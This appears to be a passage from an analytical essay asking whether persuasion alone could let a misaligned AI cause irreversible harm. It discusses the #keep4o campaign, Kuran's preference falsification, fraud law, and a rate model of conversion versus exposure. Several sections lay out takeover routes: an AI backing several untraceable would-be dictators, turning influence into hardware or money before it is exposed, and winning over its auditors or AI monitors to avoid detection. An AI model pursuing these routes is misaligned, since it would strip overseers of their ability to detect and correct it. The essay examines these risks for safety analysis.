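Lopez reports that people had been recovering since the phenomenon began, most often after the AI told a lie too blatant to overlook. This qualifies the idea that exposure can't undo influence that doesn't depend on concealment. These people had always known they were talking to an AI, so telling them that would have achieved nothing, but discovering that it had told them something false sometimes ended its influence. Lopez gives no numbers, and people who never noticed a lie would have had no such recovery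 to report.

Lopez also saw the phenomenon decline noticeably from August 2025, which she attributes to the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Users began posting about their old interests again, as identification would predict. The timing is not conclusive, because by her own description the wholly AI-written posting had already peaked in June and July, and paying users had GPT-4o back within days.

### The company's control of the servers

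OpenAI could end access to GPT-4o without persuading users that their attachment was a mistake, because the model ran on servers the company controlled. Public pressure delayed the removal by about six months for paying users but did not delay it for free users.

OpenAI backed down when users protested in August 2025, but it retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, even though posting under #keep4o peaked around then. In August, the company had just taken away the model that most people were using. By February, it had spent six months steering them to newer ones. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that regulators may have to act before attachment to a model becomes widespread. OpenAI was able to retire GPT-4o after attachment had spread, but only once most of its customers had switched to newer models.

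The campaign may also have affected GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted the model back directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Customers who prefer a warm chatbot can influence how a company builds the next one, even if they lose the one they wanted to keep.

By October 2026, the campaigners were asking for much less. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in February. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports no reply from the company. Another developer, Anthropic, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It still lets paying users talk to Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026.

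Publishing the weights would be conversion, in the sense used earlier, because anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-4o and OpenAI could not withdraw those copies even if every campaigner later changed their mind. The coalition asked for the version from March 2025, the month of the update that Lopez suspects set off the wave of personas.

Control of the servers was enough to shut GPT-4o down partly because the people who had that control were not under the model's influence. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon. If OpenAI's staff had been as attached to the model as the protesters were, they could have used the same control to keep it running.

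## Whether persuasion alone could bring a point of no return

OpenAI controlled the servers, so it could retire GPT-4o no matter how many users wanted the model back. A misaligned AI that had persuaded people but held no hardware or money might be just as easy to stop, since everything it had would depend on people who could change their minds. If so, persuasion alone could not bring about a point of no return. That depends on whom the AI persuades and what they can give it before they find out it is misaligned.

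### The case that people can take influence back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts a debate with a friend who thought society would resist a persuasive AI. The friend described an "efficient market for power", presumably meaning that so many people already compete for power that a newcomer can't easily gain more. The friend also argued that a computer can be hacked suddenly, whereas people notice strange events, adapt to new tricks and push back.

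Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep growing but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Organisations tend to give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones reliably, and even then financial controls, audits and safety rules remain. An AI that talked a manager into transferring money, for example, would still have to get past the bank and the company's auditors.

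They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that most tests of AI persuasion measure whether people will do something that requires little sacrifice, such as stating a belief or donating a £20 bonus to charity.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are hard to fool. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described "open vigilance", the habit of checking what we hear and who is telling us, which lets us accept useful information from others. He thinks stubbornness is a bigger problem than gullibility, since people who distrust vaccines, for example, have usually heard the correct account and rejected it. He also thinks propaganda is limited by people's attention rather than the supply of text, so another thousand articles on a subject would find almost no readers.

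Simon and Altay use similar reasoning in *Don't Panic Yet* (Knight First Amendment Institute) to explain why the worst predictions about generative AI in recent elections did not come true. Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* (Transformer) that deeply held political beliefs are still hard to change, even for the most persuasive models.

Influence can also fade without anyone exposing it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policies with an AI or a human persuader. Right after the conversation, the AI had moved people 12.9 percentage points further towards its position than a neutral chat had. When the researchers followed up a median of ten months later, 1.9 points of that difference remained.

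But the same experiments make it harder to rely on people resisting persuasion. The AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving away part of a £1 bonus is not really against anyone's interests, so their prediction remains largely untested. Their broader view that trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasion looks doubtful, at least in text.

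The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. This supports Mercier's point about attention, because the claims can persuade only people who read them. But hundreds of millions of people already read chatbots' replies every week.

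Mercier said in the interview, from about early 2024, that he knew little about language models. He also said that good arguments can produce the most dramatic changes of mind, and chatbots are very good at supplying arguments. Vigilance works only if people can tell good arguments from bad ones, and participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not reliably do so until they saw the correct answers.

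The charity experiment also shows that persuasion can have lasting results even if its influence fades. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity still had the money from the first decision.

### Persuasion that weakens the response

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that persuasion could bring a point of no return without any AI seizing power. For him, the important moment is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI, which may be well before a takeover. A society that has become bad at noticing and solving problems might pass that point without realising it.

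The tools he had in mind included feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say. He expected political and religious movements to use them to win and keep followers. Larger movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, so he thought the world would probably end up with fewer, stronger ideologies. People would then find it harder to agree that AI was dangerous or to cooperate on making it safe, and wars and revolutions might become more likely.

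Even small improvements in persuasion could matter, because ideas spread by repeated copying. Kokotajlo gives the example of a tool that makes a message spread 10% faster. If people make 10% more copies of one message than of its rival in every round of sharing, the first message will have about 6.7 times as many copies after 20 rounds, as long as it doesn't run out of new readers.

Exposure would do little to stop this, because a believer who asks a chatbot for the best arguments for her own faith knows what she is doing and isn't being deceived. The argument also doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, since the movements supply the goals.

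Kokotajlo labelled the essay as speculation. He expected gradual progress, improving defences and a real but not massive decline in collective reasoning. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. He based his claim that collective reasoning had already got worse over the previous decade mostly on his own impression.

He thought it improbable that better tools for arguing would help the truth to win, because the internet had not had that effect. The debunking experiments, in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, are some evidence that such tools could help. But the participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs with the chatbot. A movement that gives its followers its own chatbot has no reason to let it argue against the movement.

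The weakest step in the argument is the one from poor reasoning to a point of no return. Societies have reasoned badly for long periods and later recovered. Poor reasoning leads to a point of no return only if there is a deadline, for example because somebody builds an uncontrollable AI while everyone else is still arguing about whether it is dangerous. In that case persuasion would have delayed people's response until it was too late, but the catastrophe would come from a power other than persuasion.

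### A few people with a great deal of power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes a more direct route, in which an AI picks a few ambitious people and helps them take over a country, as Lenin and Hitler did without any AI. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. An AI with that much power behind it could have people build the machines that would eventually replace them.

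Mercier's evidence is less reassuring here, because it mostly concerns attempts to persuade large numbers of people. An AI that needs to persuade only a few people can keep looking until it finds some who are susceptible. The post cites people who have damaged their own lives for a chatbot persona, and suggests the heads of AI companies as obvious targets. Their companies' models talk to huge numbers of people and write code that runs almost everywhere.

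A ruler also doesn't need to keep everyone persuaded. The Nazi Party's share of the vote fell from 37% to 33% between Germany's two parliamentary elections of 1932, yet Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. From then on he could use the police against people who had never supported him or no longer did.

However, history is a weaker guide than the post suggests, because the post draws its examples from people who succeeded. The author admits that most people with such ambitions fail, but answers that an AI could support many candidates at once and concentrate on those making progress. Each extra candidate, though, is another person who might reveal the AI's support.

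A candidate who wins may also no longer need the AI. The post suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but to keep its influence, the AI would have to control the dictator himself. If it has no hardware of its own, he could order his engineers to switch it off.

A commenter asked what an AI would do with political power if it still could not run a civilisation without people. Another replied that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and only then take over. In that scenario, the AI uses persuasion to gain time and resources, and the robots make the takeover permanent.

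### How persuasion compares with hardware, money and infrastructure

The argument that influence won by persuasion can be reversed assumes that other kinds of power are harder to take away. That comparison is rough for an AI whose aims people have discovered.

| What the AI relies on | Whose cooperation it needs | How quickly people can withdraw it | Who has to act | Legal remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
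| Persuaded people | The people themselves, who must stay persuaded | At once, for an individual | One person for her own help; many people for a movement or government | Courts can cancel some decisions but can't change beliefs |
| Money | Banks, and sellers who accept payment | Hours or days | Often a single bank or court | Freezing accounts, ordering repayment |
| Hardware | People who supply power, parts and repairs | Minutes at one site, longer if copies run elsewhere | Each site's operator, or several governments | Seizure, orders to switch it off |
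| Infrastructure people rely on | Technicians and users | Months or years if there is no replacement | Many companies and agencies | Withdrawing licences, public takeover |

Persuasion is the only one of the four that depends directly on what people think of the AI, but ownership also depends on human cooperation. A data centre stops working if nobody supplies electricity or replaces broken parts, and money in a bank is useful only while the bank honours the claim. An AI would probably also need a person or company to hold property for it, since the law does not generally treat AI systems as owners.

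A technician repairs a server because it is her job, whatever she thinks of the AI running on it, and she will keep doing so unless somebody persuades or orders her to stop. A person who helps an AI because she believes in it may stop as soon as she loses that belief. Hardware would give an AI a much more secure basis for power once machines could supply, repair and guard it without people.

Infrastructure is hard to take back for a different reason. People may know exactly what an AI is doing and still keep it running because hospitals or payments depend on it.

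### Why private doubts may not be enough

One person can withdraw her support immediately, but a group may fail to do so even if most of its members want to. *Now Out of Never* (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, uses this problem to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. People who opposed the government hid their opinions because speaking out was dangerous, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*, so each of them could see other people's public support but not their private doubts.

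In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must openly oppose the government before she will too. The same could apply to ten officials who have all come to distrust an AI adviser. Suppose the first will object whatever the others do. The second and third will each object once two colleagues have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth will never object. Only the first official therefore speaks up.

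Now suppose a small scandal makes the second official willing to object after only one colleague has. She joins the first, the third joins them, and so on until nine of the ten have objected. The AI's support has collapsed even though the officials' private opinions of it have barely changed.

Open support is therefore a poor guide to how secure an AI's influence is. An AI that almost everyone privately distrusts could keep its position for years or lose it in a week. Public exposure helps people coordinate because each of them learns that the others know too, which they would not learn from private warnings to each official. The first objection may never come, because, as Mercier notes, employees who have seen real evidence of wrongdoing tend to keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

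### Undoing what a lie obtained

The law can reverse some of what deception achieves. In English and American law, someone who sells goods because of the buyer's fraud can usually cancel the sale and recover the goods. But if the buyer has already resold the goods to someone who paid for them without knowing of the fraud, that person can usually keep them.

In *Lewis v Averay* (1971), a student sold his car to a man who pretended to be the actor Richard Greene and paid with a worthless cheque. The man then sold the car to another student, who didn't know about the fraud. England's Court of Appeal let the second student keep it. The first student could still claim his money from the fraudster, but the claim was worth little unless he could find the fraudster.

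Quick discovery can change the result. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell*, another English case about a worthless cheque, the seller contacted the police the day after the sale. The court held that contacting them had cancelled the sale, because he had acted before the car reached an innocent buyer.

The rule can make fraud a better way to obtain property than theft. A thief generally can't pass on ownership, even to an innocent buyer, but a fraudster often can. If an AI tricked a company into selling it computers and then resold them for something it needed, the company would have a claim against the AI, or against whoever had acted for it, but might have no right to get the computers back.

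Public decisions have no exact equivalent of the innocent buyer, but they also become harder to reverse as people start to rely on them. The Southern California air board's vote still stands after the discovery of the disputed emails, whereas Romania's court annulled an election before the winner could take office. If an AI won approval for a power station through a fraudulent campaign, a court might cancel the permit before construction. Once thousands of homes depended on the electricity, cancelling the permit would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

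### A race between conversion and exposure

Even if people would withdraw an AI's influence once they discovered it, the AI can still do permanent harm by first converting that influence into something durable. As a simple illustration, suppose an AI has influence over somebody who could give it something durable. Conversion happens at a constant rate of c per month, and exposure, which ends the influence, happens at a constant rate of e per month.

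The chance that neither has happened after t months is exp(−(c + e)t). Multiplying this by c and adding up over all future times gives the chance that conversion comes first:

chance that conversion comes first = c ÷ (c + e)

If conversion takes 5 months on average and exposure takes 10, then c is 0.2 and e is 0.1, so the AI wins the race two times out of three. If both take equally long, it wins half the time. Nobody has measured these rates for a misaligned AI, so the numbers are useful only for comparing situations.

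| Situation | Chance that conversion comes first |
|---|---|
| Conversion takes 5 months on average, exposure 10 | 67% |
| Both take equally long | 50% |
| As in the first row, but influence also fades | 40% |
| As in the first row, but the AI needs three conversions in a row | 30% |
| As in the first row, but exposure happens half as often | 80% |

The row on fading is based on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If the effect faded at a constant rate, that rate was about 0.2 per month. Adding this to the rate of exposure reduces the AI's chance to 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. But most of the participants had only one short conversation, and an AI that advised someone every day could keep renewing its influence.

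The row with three conversions shows the value of the layers of control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If an AI needs approval from a manager, then a bank, then a regulator, and each step takes 5 months on average, then at each step it has a two-thirds chance of getting approval before it is exposed. Its chance of getting all three approvals is two thirds cubed, or about 30%.

Supporting several candidates at once, as the LessWrong post suggests, helps the AI only if investigators can't trace one candidate to the others. Suppose the AI backs three candidates and needs only one to succeed. If exposing any of them exposes the whole scheme, the rates of success and exposure both triple, so the AI's chance stays at two thirds. If exposing one leaves the others unaffected, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 96%.

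In the model, exposure always ends the influence, but most of the experiments contradict this. If people carry on as before after half of all exposures, the effective rate of exposure halves and the AI's chance rises to 80%. The constant rates are also unrealistic, because exposure might become more likely as more people learn of the plan, or less likely as the AI gains the means to hide it.

### When the AI has persuaded the people who check it

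Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. Persuading an auditor may help such an AI more than persuading a thousand voters. If auditors would have made half of the discoveries, winning them over halves the rate of exposure, and if they would have made all of them, the AI is never exposed and has no time limit.

This could happen if an auditor merely came to believe that a worrying result was caused by a fault in the test, without becoming the AI's ally. She would then honestly report that she had found nothing serious, and her colleagues would have no lie to detect.

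Several independent checks reduce this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, among other things, having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. But Kokotajlo points out that AI systems may be easier than people to win over with specially designed messages. Someone who steals a copy of an AI can try an enormous number of messages on it until one works, which nobody can do with a human auditor. Checks that rely on the same AI model, or on staff who get their information from it, could also fail together.

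### Giving AI power knowingly

Exposing AI persuasion can't help if people already know they are handing over authority. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The argument for handing over authority is that once an AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

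Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against such a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome one.

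Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He compared government by AI to autocracy and wrote that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat made better decisions. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his statement at length. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

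Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more autonomy for AI is often desirable (summarized in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he did not address his earlier remarks, including one from February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

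The public positions in this dispute are therefore closer than they seem. Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject government by AI, and all three work for companies whose products automate more and more work. They leave open how much work people can delegate before losing the ability to take it back.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between levels of human control. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A passenger in a self-driving car no longer steers, but she still chooses the destination and can get out. She would lose more control if she forgot how to drive and had no other way to travel.

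The same problem could arise in AI development. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei says the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Staff keep higher-level control as long as they can review and replace the code. If they no longer understood the code well enough to do that, they could know exactly how much they had delegated and still be unable to stop delegating.

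The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear on a larger scale, that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In the model, such a society would have to change its mind before it became too dependent on AI to act on the decision. The timing of exposure would no longer matter, since nothing was hidden.

An AI could also openly try to change what people want. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* points out that an AI with unusual values could write essays, make videos or mention its values to the billions of people it talks to. This might achieve more of its goals than a small chance of taking over the world would, and it would not require deception. If the AI was already open about its role and aims, labelling its messages or publishing those aims would reveal nothing new.

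A gradual shift in people's values toward the AI's is the clearest way persuasion alone, without any conversion, could have permanent effects. People who have come to share the AI's values don't want to return to their old ones, even if they remember exactly how they changed. The change might also be harmless, or even an improvement, and the essay leaves open whether a gradual shift that benefited everyone would be bad. A harmful shift would probably have to be slow, because opinions drift back quickly after a single conversation and people hold their political beliefs firmly. That would give those who disagreed time to object, and to switch the AI off if they still controlled the servers.
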